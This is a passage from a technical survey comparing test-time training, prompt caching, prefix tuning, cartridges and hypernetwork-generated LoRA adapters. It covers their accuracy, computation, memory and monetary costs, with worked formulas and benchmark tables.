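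Newer models also benefit. On BBH, Context Tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 63.1% to 69.1%, and that of a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 63.5% to 66.7%.

### Training on failed attempts

Test-time training can also use text other than correct examples of a task. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model on several attempts at the problem it has to solve. For each question, their method, TTT-Consolidate, takes eight solutions written by various models, trains a new LoRA adapter for a few steps to predict their text, and then has the adapted model solve the problem with only the question in its prompt.

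Training a model to predict wrong solutions would normally make it repeat their mistakes. Wu and colleagues try to prevent this with an outer training loop before the method is used. In this loop, they repeatedly adapt the model to a group of attempts, compare its new solution with a good one from GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and change the adapter's starting values so that the next adaptation works better. They built a collection of 12,810 mathematics problems with groups of attempts for this loop and a later round of reinforcement learning.

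They tested the method on ten sets of mathematics and science questions, with two small Qwen3 models. In the table, "reading" means putting the eight attempts in the prompt and asking for a better solution. The result shown for it is from the best variant they tried. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens without seeing any attempts.

| Average accuracy, % | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
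|---|---|---|
| Reading, all eight attempts wrong | 13.0 | 19.6 |
| TTT-Consolidate, all eight wrong | 23.6 | 40.8 |
| Reading, up to three right | 25.8 | 34.9 |
| TTT-Consolidate, up to three right | 35.4 | 57.6 |
| Extended thinking, no attempts | 28.5 | 46.7 |

When all eight attempts were wrong, training the model on them worked far better than putting them in the prompt, but still worse than ignoring them and having the model think for longer. Training scored about 5 points below longer thinking for the smaller model. For the larger one, Wu and colleagues report a gap of 4.5 points, but the scores in their table imply 5.9. They also report a gain of 22.6 points over putting the attempts in the prompt for the larger model, but the averages in the appendix give 21.2.

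Several controls suggest that the adapter learns useful reasoning from the wrong attempts. The smaller model averaged 7.5% before adapting to any attempts and 22.0% afterwards. Training on attempts at other problems lowered the score to 4.0%. Training a separate adapter on each of the eight attempts and taking a vote gave 11.7%, so the attempts have to be combined during training. In another test, where most attempts were correct, the researchers swapped the right and wrong final answers but left the reasoning unchanged. TTT-Consolidate lost 5 to 17 points, whereas one of the reading methods lost up to 64, which suggests that it had mainly been counting answers.

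The researchers collected 40 attempts per question and picked eight wrong ones, even for questions that most of the models could answer, so "all eight wrong" does not mean that the questions were especially hard. In ordinary use, eight failures in a row would usually mean the question is hard, and the method might then recover fewer right answers.

The method also depends on its outer loop. On AIME 2026, the larger model scored 14.2% with plain TTT on eight wrong attempts and 39.1% with the full method, while extended thinking scored 68.3%. With up to three correct attempts, TTT-Consolidate reached 47.6%, compared with 61.7% when the model read the attempts and thought about them. For an ordinary reasoning model with a few failed attempts, it therefore makes sense to try longer thinking before training on the attempts.

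### Signs that the training has gone wrong

Overfitting is the most likely problem with so few examples. In the list task, a model that answers [4, 3] to [6, 1, 8, 2] is probably repeating an output it memorised. Lu and colleagues found that without its safeguards, the mask and the random dropping of tokens, Context Tuning's accuracy on MMLU fell to 40.2%, below the 41.2% from prompting alone.

A falling training loss does not rule out overfitting, because the loss also falls when the model memorises the examples. With ten examples, a user can train on eight and test on the other two, repeat this until every example has been tested once, and compare the ten results with those from prompting. If training looks worthwhile, the user can then train the final adapter on all ten examples with the same settings.

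When several tasks share an adapter, the model can apply the wrong task's rule. Suppose a second list task is to drop the smallest number and reverse the rest. Given [6, 1, 8, 2], a model trained on both tasks might answer [2, 8, 6] even when the first task is intended. ARC puzzles look alike in the same way, and sharing an adapter cut the number solved from 29 to 22. On BBH, a shared adapter improved accuracy, because each task comes with its own instructions and some tasks are closely related. Vakde handles many puzzles in one model by training a separate vector for each, which identifies the puzzle.

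If accuracy stays flat or falls on problems that need several steps, more training on answers without reasoning is unlikely to help. It is better to let the unadapted model write out its reasoning first, and train an adapter only if the model still makes the same kind of mistake.

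## Counting the cost of each method

Test-time training (TTT) takes far more computation than putting the same examples in a prompt, but a prompt adds computation to every query. Which method uses less in total depends on the length of the prompt, the amount of training and the number of queries.

### Operations per token

For each token, a model multiplies nearly every weight by a number and adds the result to a sum. That is two operations per weight, so a forward pass through a model with N weights takes about 2N operations per token. Llama 3.1 8B, with eight billion weights, needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations for each token it reads or writes.

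Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on every layer's output (another 2N operations per token) and on every weight (2N more). Full fine-tuning therefore takes about 6N operations per token. A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights frozen, so training it skips nearly all of the calculation for the weights and takes about 4N. That saves only a third of the computation, even though the adapter may have less than a thousandth as many trainable weights as the model. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) similarly reports that training fewer weights in CLIP, a model that links images and text, did not necessarily save time if each step still ran forward and backward through the whole model.

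LoRA saves much more memory than computation. The usual training algorithm, Adam, stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight it trains. At 16 bits per number, these would take 48 GB for all of Llama 3.1 8B, on top of 16 GB for the weights. For a rank-16 adapter on the query and value matrices, they take about 40 MB.

Attention adds a cost that grows with the square of the prompt's length, because each token attends to all the tokens before it. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, give a formula for this cost. For each pair of tokens, it counts four operations per layer for every entry in the query vectors. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 such entries, so each pair costs 4 × 32 × 4,096 = 524,288 operations. A prompt of n tokens contains about n²/2 pairs, so reading it takes

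2N · n + 524,288 · n²/2

operations. For 10,000 tokens of demonstrations, the first term is 1.6 × 10¹⁴ and the second is 2.6 × 10¹³, which adds 16%. The two terms are equal at about 61,000 tokens. In the Banking77 prompts that filled a window of 128,000 tokens, attention would account for about two thirds of the computation.

These costs depend on the number of tokens, not the number of examples. Perez and Gabín (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, compared a few long examples with a larger number of short ones under the same token budget. Across six models and two sets of questions, the short examples were generally the better use of those tokens.

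### Memory

The KV cache holds a key and a value for every token in every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 32 query heads in a layer share eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, and each number takes two bytes. The cache per token is therefore

2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

and 10,000 tokens of demonstrations take about 1.3 GB. The rank-16 adapter described above takes 14 MB, about a hundredth as much.

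In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) calculated costs for the same model on GSM8K, assuming 128-token answers.

| Prompt | Prompt tokens | KV cache | Operations per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 69 | 25 MB | 3.2 × 10¹² |
| Eight worked examples | 1,602 | 216 MB | 2.9 × 10¹³ |
| The same, with the examples cached | 1,602 | 216 MB | 3.3 × 10¹² |

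The formulas above reproduce the operation counts to within about 3%, and they give the same memory figures if a megabyte is 2²⁰ bytes. The last row shows that caching removes nearly all the computation that the examples added, but none of the memory.

### When training pays for itself

*CPU-ARC* (2026), which replaces repeated reasoning with stored programs, uses a break-even formula that also applies here. If a method costs B once and lowers the cost per query from S to C, it breaks even after B / (S − C) queries.

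Suppose a user trains an adapter on T tokens and can then drop a prompt of P tokens. Training costs 4N · T and each query saves 2N · P, so the break-even point is

4NT / 2NP = 2T / P

queries. The size of the model cancels out. Training on 5 million tokens costs as much as reading a 10,000-token prompt 1,000 times, or about 860 times if the cost of the prompt includes attention.

The procedure that Akyürek and colleagues used on ARC goes through 250 training prompts twice, so it would train on five million tokens if each prompt held 10,000. Ten passes over the same 10,000 tokens of examples, without rearranging them into many prompts, would take only 100,000 tokens and lower the break-even point to 20 queries. How the examples are turned into training data can therefore matter more than the length of the prompt.

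This calculation assumes that training makes the examples in the prompt unnecessary. But the most accurate method in the Gemma 2 comparison kept them after fine-tuning, and TTT usually does too. The model then still has to process the examples for every query, so the compute used for training is never recovered and is worthwhile only if the answers improve.

### The case for training in 2022

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) made the best-known argument that training a model on examples takes less computation than putting them in the prompt. They pointed out that processing k examples along with a query takes about k + 1 times as much computation as processing the query alone. Their alternative, (IA)³, trains a few vectors that rescale the model's keys, values and inner activations.

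Their recipe, trained on 20 to 70 examples per task, gave more accurate answers than prompting a model 16 times as large. The smaller model, T0, had already had extra training on a wide range of other tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The argument from compute was stronger. During development, they trained for 1,000 steps on eight examples at a time. If training on an example takes twice as much compute as reading it, the whole run used about as much as 500 queries to the same model with 32 examples in each prompt.

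Liu and colleagues knew that a model could cache its examples, but the memory required looked prohibitive. They calculated that caching 32 examples of 512 tokens each would take over 144 GB in GPT-3. This was hypothetical, since GPT-3's window held only an eighth of those tokens. Llama 3.1 8B can fit all of them in its window, and its cache would take 2.1 GB, or 72 times less. The cache is smaller because Llama stores each number in half the space, has a third as many layers and uses a twelfth as many numbers for each key and value.

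Longer context windows also allow more expensive prompts. Without caching, a user with a 100,000-token many-shot prompt would pay to process the whole prompt again for each query.

### What prompt caching changes

Prompt caching keeps the keys and values of a prompt's opening tokens after the first request and reuses them for later ones. With 10,000 tokens of demonstrations in the cache, Llama 3.1 8B processes only the new query and the answer, but these tokens still attend to the demonstrations. For a 200-token query and a 100-token answer, that attention takes about 1.6 × 10¹² operations, roughly a hundredth of what reprocessing the demonstrations would take. Caching therefore raises the break-even point for training on 5 million tokens from about 1,000 queries to about 100,000.

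Providers pass on much of this saving. The table gives prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* in late 2026.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | $8 | $8 |
| Writing to the cache | $10 for 5 minutes, $16 for 1 hour | $10 for 30 minutes, $20 for 12 hours |
| Reading from the cache | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Output | $40 | $40 |

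For 1,000 queries, a 10,000-token prompt costs $80 without caching. If the cache never expires between queries, it costs $2.10 with Fable and $4.10 with Astra. These discounts used to be much smaller. When OpenAI announced caching for GPT-4o and o1-preview in *Prompt caching (automatic!)*, the discount on repeated input was 50%, compared with 95% for Astra now. Anthropic takes 97.5% off for Fable, but 90% for most of its models.

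The discount applies only if the beginning of the new prompt exactly matches a cached one, so OpenAI recommends putting stable material first and anything that changes at the end. A fixed set of demonstrations followed by the query meets this condition, but choosing new demonstrations for each query usually doesn't. This favours the mixed prompts described earlier, which put a large fixed block of examples before a few that resemble the query.

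*Parsing the Stream* (2026) measured how the structure of a prompt affects the cost of a long-running agent. A program that rebuilt the opening of the prompt for each request never got a cache hit and cost $2.06, slightly more than the $2.03 it cost without caching. When the program only added text to the end of the prompt, caching reduced the cost to about $0.37.

The cost also depends on the time between queries. Suppose a company gets one customer message an hour. A five-minute cache would expire before each new message, so the company would pay the write price of $0.10 for 10,000 tokens each time instead of the ordinary $0.08. With OpenAI's 12-hour cache, the prompt would cost about $0.24 for twelve hourly messages, compared with $0.96 without caching.

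Short prompts can miss the discount because OpenAI's recent models cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. If the company's 16 demonstrations and instruction came to 960 tokens, adding two more 60-token messages would make the prompt long enough to cache. On GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, each reading of the longer prompt from the cache would then cost about one eighteenth as much as reading the shorter prompt at the ordinary price.

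Cached keys and values also take up the provider's memory. Microsoft's *prompt caching* explains that its extended caches move them to storage near the processor when memory is full. OpenAI says a cache's minimum lifetime determines when a request qualifies for the lower price, but doesn't guarantee that the model will reuse the stored tensors or answer faster.

### Editing the context

Removing tokens from a prompt seems an obvious way to save money, but it can break the cache. According to *Context Has a Price* (2026), the S tokens after the change lose their cache hit once and cost an extra 1 − c each, where c is the price of a cached token as a share of the ordinary price. If the edit removes D tokens, it saves c · D on each later request. Removal therefore pays off after about

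(1 − c) · S / (c · D)

requests. Suppose someone deletes a useless 1,000-token example from the start of a 10,000-token prompt on GPT-6.2 Astra, where c is 0.05. The other 9,000 tokens lose their cache hit, and the edit pays off after 171 requests. Deleting the last example instead costs almost nothing. An example that lowers accuracy should of course go in either case.

An agent on a long task has more to gain from editing its context, which keeps growing with search results, program output and the agent's own notes. Shao and colleagues keep the context in a file that the model can rewrite with ordinary programming commands. The model can delete old search results, shorten long output or update a list of findings, as well as add text. They call a model that works this way a Context Language Model (CLM).

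Editing the context immediately requires a lot of extra computation. In one example, Qwen3.6-27B processes a 20,000-token prompt and generates 500 more tokens. This takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations if the first 18,000 tokens are still in the cache, 5.7 × 10¹⁴ after an edit in the middle, and 10.8 × 10¹⁴ after an edit at the start. Editing saves computation overall only if the shorter context saves more in later steps than the edit added.

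In tests, CLMs scored higher and used fewer operations than methods that summarise or remove old context in fixed ways. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research over many documents, Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.4% as a CLM, a relative gain of 11.4% over the strongest alternative, with 21.5% fewer operations. On ten software tasks lasting up to 12 hours, the CLM scored 44.6 against 42.3 for automatic summaries and used 59% fewer operations. These totals include the extra operations caused by broken caches.

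The method depends on the model's ability to manage its context. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 28.8% on BrowseComp-Plus as a CLM, below the 34.7% it scored with automatic summaries. After reinforcement learning, both methods scored about 42%, and the CLM used 39% fewer operations than the summary method.

Shao and colleagues also changed the serving software to keep the cached keys and values of text that comes after an edit. This cut computation by another 35% at about the same accuracy. The method is approximate because the model computed those keys and values while the old text was still in its context.

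These tasks all involve long histories of an agent's work, so they don't show whether a model can identify when deleting demonstrations from a few-shot prompt is safe.

### Minutes of training for one answer

TTT uses a lot of compute per query on ARC, where each puzzle has only one to three queries. Akyürek and colleagues report that training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is about 7 minutes per puzzle. Savings on so few queries can't make up for this time, so only the gain in accuracy can justify it.

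The monetary cost is modest. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) gives a rental price of $21.96 an hour for a machine with eight A100s, or $2.74 per A100. At that rate, 12 hours on one A100 cost about $33, or 33 cents per puzzle. Someone with one valuable problem might pay that, but the method is too slow for a service that has to reply within seconds.

The time per query is much lower on Big-Bench Hard, where most tasks have 240 test queries. The whole process took about 15 minutes, which is under four seconds per query even if that time covers only one task.

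### Costs outside the operation count

Long answers can cost more than long prompts. At Fable's prices, 50 output tokens cost as much as reading 10,000 tokens from the cache. If a reasoning model reads 10,000 tokens of cached demonstrations and writes 5,000 tokens, the output costs 100 times as much as the demonstrations. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for its AI agents. Between 81% and 98% of their input tokens came from the cache, so output and reasoning accounted for most of the cost.

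Demonstrations can therefore affect cost more by changing the length of the answer than by lengthening the prompt. In an experiment described earlier, worked examples made a model's reasoning on MATH500 about 1,450 tokens longer on average. At Fable's output price, those extra tokens would cost nearly six cents per question, about 29 times as much as reading a 10,000-token prompt from the cache.

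Long prompts also add delay. An A100 can perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so Llama 3.1 8B needs more than half a second to process 10,000 new tokens before it starts to answer. Caching can remove most of that delay, and OpenAI lets developers load a prompt into the cache before the first user arrives. A fine-tuned model without a long prompt has no such delay, but TTT makes the first user wait for the training to finish.

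Adapters take much less storage than caches when many users have different examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, storing a 10,000-token cache for each of 1,000 users would take 1.3 TB, while 1,000 rank-16 adapters would take 14 GB. An operator could instead store only the text of the examples, which takes very little space, and rebuild each cache when needed, but the model would have to process all the examples again each time. An adapter that changes keys and values can't share a cache with the original model, so combining the two methods requires a separate cache for each such adapter.

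Switching between adapters takes time. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) measured an average of 4.4 seconds to load one in an image-generation service, although the service could often hide the delay by loading adapters early. Times for language models may be very different. Liu and colleagues noted that methods that change weights also make it harder to process queries for different tasks in one batch, and they designed (IA)³ to avoid this.

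Training also takes more engineering. A company can change an office rule in its prompt in a minute, but updating an adapter takes new training data, another training run and new tests. The company may also have to train again when the underlying model changes. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the models they are based on. A new customer who wants to train would have to use another provider or run an open model.

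For a small job, these costs easily outweigh any saving on tokens. If the company's prompt is about 1,000 tokens long, processing it for 100,000 messages costs $10 on Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, even without caching. Training a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B took 3.4 hours in the security study that gave the A100 price, or about $9 at the same rate. The company would save at most a dollar and would then have to pay for a machine to run the adapted model.

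### The four methods compared

The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B with 10,000 tokens of demonstrations, 200-token queries and 100-token answers. Fine-tuning and TTT both train a rank-16 adapter on 5 million tokens. Fine-tuning uses short examples and then drops the demonstrations from the prompt. TTT uses 10,000-token training prompts, so it needs extra computation for attention, and it keeps the demonstrations in the prompt. The last column excludes the 16 GB that the model itself takes up and the temporary training memory.

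| Method | One-off cost (operations) | Cost per query (operations) | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | None | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 GB during each query |
| Cached ICL | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ each time the cache has to be filled | 6.4 × 10¹² | 1.3 GB for as long as the cache lasts |
| Fine-tuning | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 4.8 × 10¹² | 14 MB for each adapter |
| TTT with cached demonstrations | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ for each new task | 6.4 × 10¹² | 14 MB for the adapter and 1.3 GB for the cache, until the task is finished |

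## Keeping the benefit without the repeated cost

Cached demonstrations take up memory for as long as the cache lasts, and test-time training adds a training run for every new task. Researchers have tried to avoid both by training a short cache in advance, by training a second network to predict a weight update, and by building models that change some of their own weights as they process input. Most of the computation then happens before the user's task arrives, so success on that task depends heavily on what the earlier training covered.

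### A cache learned in advance

Prefix tuning, a method from 2021, puts m trainable keys and values in front of the prompt's own keys and values in every layer:

K′ = [P_K ; K] and V′ = [P_V ; V]

Here K and V come from the tokens of the prompt, P_K and P_V hold the trainable vectors, and the semicolon stacks one set on top of the other. Attention then averages over both sets:

output = Σ αᵢ pᵢ + Σ βⱼ vⱼ

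The pᵢ are the trainable values, the vⱼ are the prompt's values, and the shares αᵢ and βⱼ together sum to one. Gradient descent adjusts the trainable vectors while the model's weights stay fixed.

Ordinary ICL is the special case in which the prefix vectors P_K and P_V come directly from the demonstrations, without training. Context Tuning starts from the same vectors and trains them on the few demonstrations. ReasonCACHE, by Gupta and colleagues, trains the prefix beforehand on a large set of worked solutions and reuses it for every new problem.

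For their hardest tests, Gupta and colleagues trained a prefix for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions of up to 4,096 tokens from OpenThoughts-3, a large collection of long solutions. The model then answered 41.92% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, more than with LoRA or full fine-tuning on the same data. They report a lead of about 11% over full fine-tuning. If that is a relative gain, it amounts to about eight of the 198 questions and could easily be due to chance. The model also wrote 34% less than the fully fine-tuned one.

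With the prefix, accuracy on AIME stayed at about 13%, its level before training, while LoRA and full fine-tuning lowered it to about 10%. Gupta and colleagues suspect the length limit is the cause, since competition problems often need longer solutions than the ones they kept.

On GSM8K, ReasonCACHE used the older Llama 2 and trained the prefix on MetaMathQA, which has about 400,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The prefix scored 44.8 points higher than the best few-shot prompt and needed 90% less computation at inference, but the prompt contained only a few solutions. With little training data, the prefix did about as well as ICL or better, and its large lead came from adding far more data. ReasonCACHE therefore suits a developer who has thousands of solutions and wants to store the skill compactly, but it does not replace a prompt for someone who has only ten.

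The prefix also looks more efficient than LoRA on GSM8K, where it reached 50% accuracy with 59% less data and 46% fewer trained parameters. However, every method in that comparison used the same learning rate, which may not have suited them all equally well. The GPQA tests had used a rate 100 times higher for LoRA and prefixes than for full fine-tuning.

### What a prefix can express that an adapter cannot

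Gupta and colleagues explain these results with a geometric argument. Attention can only average the values it is given. Suppose a prompt has two tokens whose representations are multiples of each other, so that their values are (2, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0). Every average of them is also a multiple of (1, 0, 0). If the task requires the output (0, 1, 0) for some tokens and (0, 0, 1) for others, attention cannot produce either output.

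A LoRA adapter on the value matrix still acts on the same two token representations. It might change the values to (2, 1, 0) and (5, 2.5, 0), but they remain multiples of each other, however high the adapter's rank. A prefix can contain the values (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), along with keys that match each one to the right tokens.

In general, an adapter of rank r adds at most min(t, r) new directions, where t is the number of independent directions among the prompt's token representations. A prefix adds at most m. As long as unused directions remain, the prefix can express more than the adapter if

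m > min(t, r)

and the adapter can express more if the inequality is reversed. With a varied prompt, a rank-64 adapter therefore has the advantage over a prefix of 32 tokens.

At equal storage, the formula usually favours the prefix. The rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B in the cost calculations uses as much memory as a prefix of about 100 tokens. But the theorem covers only a single attention layer and changes to its attention matrices, while many adapters also change the feed-forward networks. It also shows only what each method can represent, and training may not find the best solution.

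### A trained cache for one long text

A prefix can also replace a particular text. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a prefix, which they call a cartridge, for a long document that many users will ask questions about, such as a company's annual report.

Training the prefix to predict the document's own text did not work well. The model could then reproduce the document almost perfectly, with a cache 107 times smaller, but it answered other kinds of questions about it poorly. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore developed a procedure called self-study:

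1. Cut the document into pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens and put one piece in the model's prompt.
2. Have the model write a question or request about the piece and then answer it. A general instruction, such as to summarise or to suggest a use for the information, keeps the requests varied.
3. Remove the piece, attach the prefix, and train the prefix until the model predicts each token of this conversation with nearly the same probabilities as before.

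The last step is called context distillation. Its loss is

L = Σ KL( p(next token | piece, text so far) ‖ p(next token | prefix, text so far) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

On average, cartridges matched the quality of having the document in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory, and they let a server generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory saving ranged from about 10 times on patient records to 100 times on research papers.

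The test closest to learning a task was translating Kalamang, a language with very little written material, using a grammar book. The book has 484,000 tokens and the context window of Llama 3.1 8B holds only 128,000, but self-study uses one piece of the book at a time. With the cartridge, the model scored 11.0 chrF points higher than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its prompt. chrF measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short runs of characters. The model did about as well with the cartridge as with a 60,000-token version of the book that people had edited down to the useful parts.

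Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters in the same way. On MMLU, whose questions were unrelated to the document, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapters grew to about 1 GB. With cartridges of similar size, it fell only to 54.3%. Cartridges therefore seem to do less damage to the model's other abilities than LoRA adapters do. The model can also use two cartridges in one prompt without further training. With one for AMD's annual report and one for Pepsi's, it was better at predicting answers that needed both reports than it was with a single cartridge.

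Training a cartridge for Llama 3.1 8B took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. At a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, that is up to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, enough to read a full 128,000-token prompt about 2,300 times. With caching, a server has to read the prompt only once, so a cartridge rarely saves computation overall. Its main benefit is that it uses less memory, which lets one GPU serve many more users at once.

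Self-study could in principle turn thousands of labelled bank messages into a cartridge, but the tests covered documents, so they do not show whether a cartridge preserves a rule the model must infer from many examples. For a handful of demonstrations, the cache is already small, and the training would take far more compute than it saved.

### Predicting the weight update from a document

Half an hour of training is too slow when a user submits a document along with the first question about it. A hypernetwork cuts the wait to less than a second because it has already been trained on many other documents to predict the weight update for a new one.

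Three systems from 2026 work this way. In each, the hypernetwork uses the language model's internal representations of the document to build a LoRA adapter, so the document no longer has to be in the prompt. During training, gradient descent updates only the hypernetwork, backpropagating the error in the adapted model's answers through the frozen language model.

Doc-to-LoRA, by Charakorn and colleagues, builds the update for each layer from the representations that enter that layer. For long documents, it makes an adapter for each piece and joins them into one of higher rank. Its training objective is context distillation:

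minimise KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + H(c)) )

Here c is the document, x a question, y the answer, θ the frozen weights and H the hypernetwork. Doc-to-LoRA minimises this quantity once, over a huge collection of documents, while self-study minimises a similar one for each new document.

In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add 148 memory tokens after the document and collect the model's representations of them at every layer. A small transformer passes information between layers in both directions, then generates the adapter. They argue that this resembles ordinary training, where the right change to an early layer depends on the layers after it.

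CLIK, from *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also generates the whole adapter together. It divides the adapter into small blocks of numbers that attend to one another and to every token of the document. When the researchers removed this coordination and gave the hypernetwork about the same number of weights in other parts, the average score on six question-answering tests fell from 30.0 to 11.4.

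| | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE | CLIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model in the main tests | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| Training | Imitating the model's answers with the document in its prompt | Reconstructing and completing 6 billion tokens of text, then answering questions | Imitating the model's answers with the document in its prompt |
| Time to make an adapter | Under 1 second | 0.3 seconds | 0.4 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
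| SQuAD score, as a share of the score with the passage in the prompt | 82.5% | 73% | 65% |

The systems used different language models, training data and scoring, so the last row doesn't show that Doc-to-LoRA works best. According to Zhong and colleagues, Doc-to-LoRA's training data included SQuAD itself, while CLIK trained only on general web pages and questions written about them.

All three are much faster than training on each document. On 100 SQuAD passages, Charakorn and colleagues found that ordinary context distillation with 100 generated questions took over ten minutes per passage and reached 65.0% of the score obtained with the passage in the prompt. Doc-to-LoRA, which had already been trained on effectively millions of passages, took less than a tenth of a second and reached 86.6%.

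Liu and colleagues also report that SHINE scored 63.6 on SQuAD, against 59.4 for the best of several TTT methods. The comparison was unequal because the TTT methods had to store 200 passages in one set of weights, whereas SHINE made a separate adapter for each passage. The starting models also had different scores without any passage, 32.7 for the TTT methods and 22.0 for SHINE.

### How much of the document survives

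Zhong and colleagues made the best comparison of the three systems by retraining Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE with the same language model, training passages and adapter size as CLIK. The table shows the average F1 score on six question-answering datasets and the accuracy on two tests that the model could not answer from memory. One test used pairs of passages that were identical except for one invented fact, and the other used passages about fictional people and places.

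| Method | Average F1 | Invented fact, % correct | Fictional subjects, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 16.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 13.6 | 43.2 | 44.9 |
| SHINE | 21.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| CLIK | 30.0 | 72.5 | 67.4 |
| Document in the prompt | 50.4 | 93.8 | 91.4 |

CLIK did best on all three measures, but it recovered only about 40% of the F1 gain from putting the document in the prompt. Doc-to-LoRA's F1 was lower than with no document, mainly because its answers were too long. On SQuAD, its answers contained 79.1% of the words in the correct answers, close to CLIK's 81.7%, but only 20.2% of the words in its answers were correct. Accuracy is a better indication than F1 of how much each adapter had stored.

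The comparison may still favour CLIK, since CLIK's developers ran it. SHINE seems not to have had its usual training on 6 billion tokens, and CLIK used about three times as much computation in training as the other two. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged the other hypernetworks to match the size of CLIK's, SHINE's score rose to 25.3 and Doc-to-LoRA's to 13.7, both still below CLIK's.

Adapters do worst when a document contradicts something the model has already learned. In a test with altered versions of well-known facts, CLIK's answers matched the document 56.1% of the time and the original fact 32.4%. With the document in the prompt, the model's answers matched it 84.7% of the time. A model could similarly confuse a company's unusual office rule with more common practice.

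Longer texts are also harder to store. When Liu and colleagues surrounded SQuAD passages with irrelevant ones, up to about 2,000 tokens in total, SHINE's score fell from 63.6 to 37.5. With the same text in the prompt, the score fell only from 86.8 to 84.9. Doc-to-LoRA could find a four-digit number in 40,000 tokens after training on texts of at most 256 tokens, but storing one number is much easier than storing everything a user might ask about.

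How the systems handle tasks unlike their training is less clear. Charakorn and colleagues tested an extreme case, giving the hypernetwork the question and leaving the passage in the prompt. The answers contained 58.7% of the correct words, compared with 74.0% in the normal arrangement, but hardly any of what the model wrote was relevant. Some information from the question had reached the adapter, but the model could not use it properly.

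None of these tests used demonstrations of a new task. Charakorn and colleagues mention an earlier hypernetwork, MEND, that compresses few-shot examples into a prefix, but they designed their own system for information in general. The closest evidence comes from a conversation test of CLIK, in which the researchers added earlier questions and the model's own answers to the text the hypernetwork read. On ROPES, which asks readers to apply background knowledge to a new situation, F1 rose from 49.4 to 62.1. On SQuAD, it rose only from 46.3 to 47.9, whereas leaving the earlier exchanges in the prompt raised it to 56.9. The exchanges probably taught the model how to phrase its answers. They contained no new rule, so the test does not show that an adapter could learn one.

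### Where the cost went

Training CLIK took 39,100 hours of processor time, which would cost about $107,000 at the A100 price used earlier. Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE took about 13,000 hours each in the same comparison. Users who download a trained hypernetwork avoid this cost, but each hypernetwork works with only one language model, so a new model requires new training.

Once trained, a hypernetwork saves more memory than time. For a 2,048-token document, making CLIK's adapter took 427 milliseconds, while processing the document as a prompt took 182. Once the document was in the adapter or the cache, the model started its next answer after about 4 milliseconds. The adapter used 40.5 MiB of memory and the cache used 288 MiB. As a result, a server handling 32 different documents at once generated about 60% more tokens per second with adapters.

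Simpler ways of saving memory kept more of the document than CLIK did. SnapKV, which keeps only the most relevant part of the KV cache, scored 39.4 on the six datasets with 36 MiB per document, compared with 30.0 for CLIK, but it has to process the document again for each new question to choose that part. LLMLingua-2, which shortens the text, scored 32.9 at a quarter of the original length.

Replacing a few-shot prompt with an adapter can save no memory at all. CLIK's adapter is as large as the cache of 288 tokens, so a shorter prompt takes less memory than the adapter. The company's 960-token prompt would need about 135 MiB in Qwen3-4B. Replacing it with an adapter would save less than 100 MiB, and the model might then apply the office rule less reliably.

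A smaller version, CLIK-B, needs much less storage. Zhong and colleagues noticed that most parts of the adapters hardly changed from one document to another, so they trained those parts once for all documents and had the hypernetwork predict only the rest. This cut storage to 2.8 MiB per document, the size of a 20-token cache, but average F1 fell from 30.0 to 26.4.

### A weight update from the query alone

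In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, Khan, Ramji and colleagues (2026) use a hypernetwork to predict the adapter from the query alone, without a document or demonstrations. They trained it on about 1.3 million questions with answers in mathematics, coding, science and medicine, and it learned which changes to the model's weights made the correct answers more probable.

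A single query rarely determines one best update, so the hypernetwork predicts a range of them. In the direct version, it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every number in the adapter. An adapter is then

μ + σ · ε

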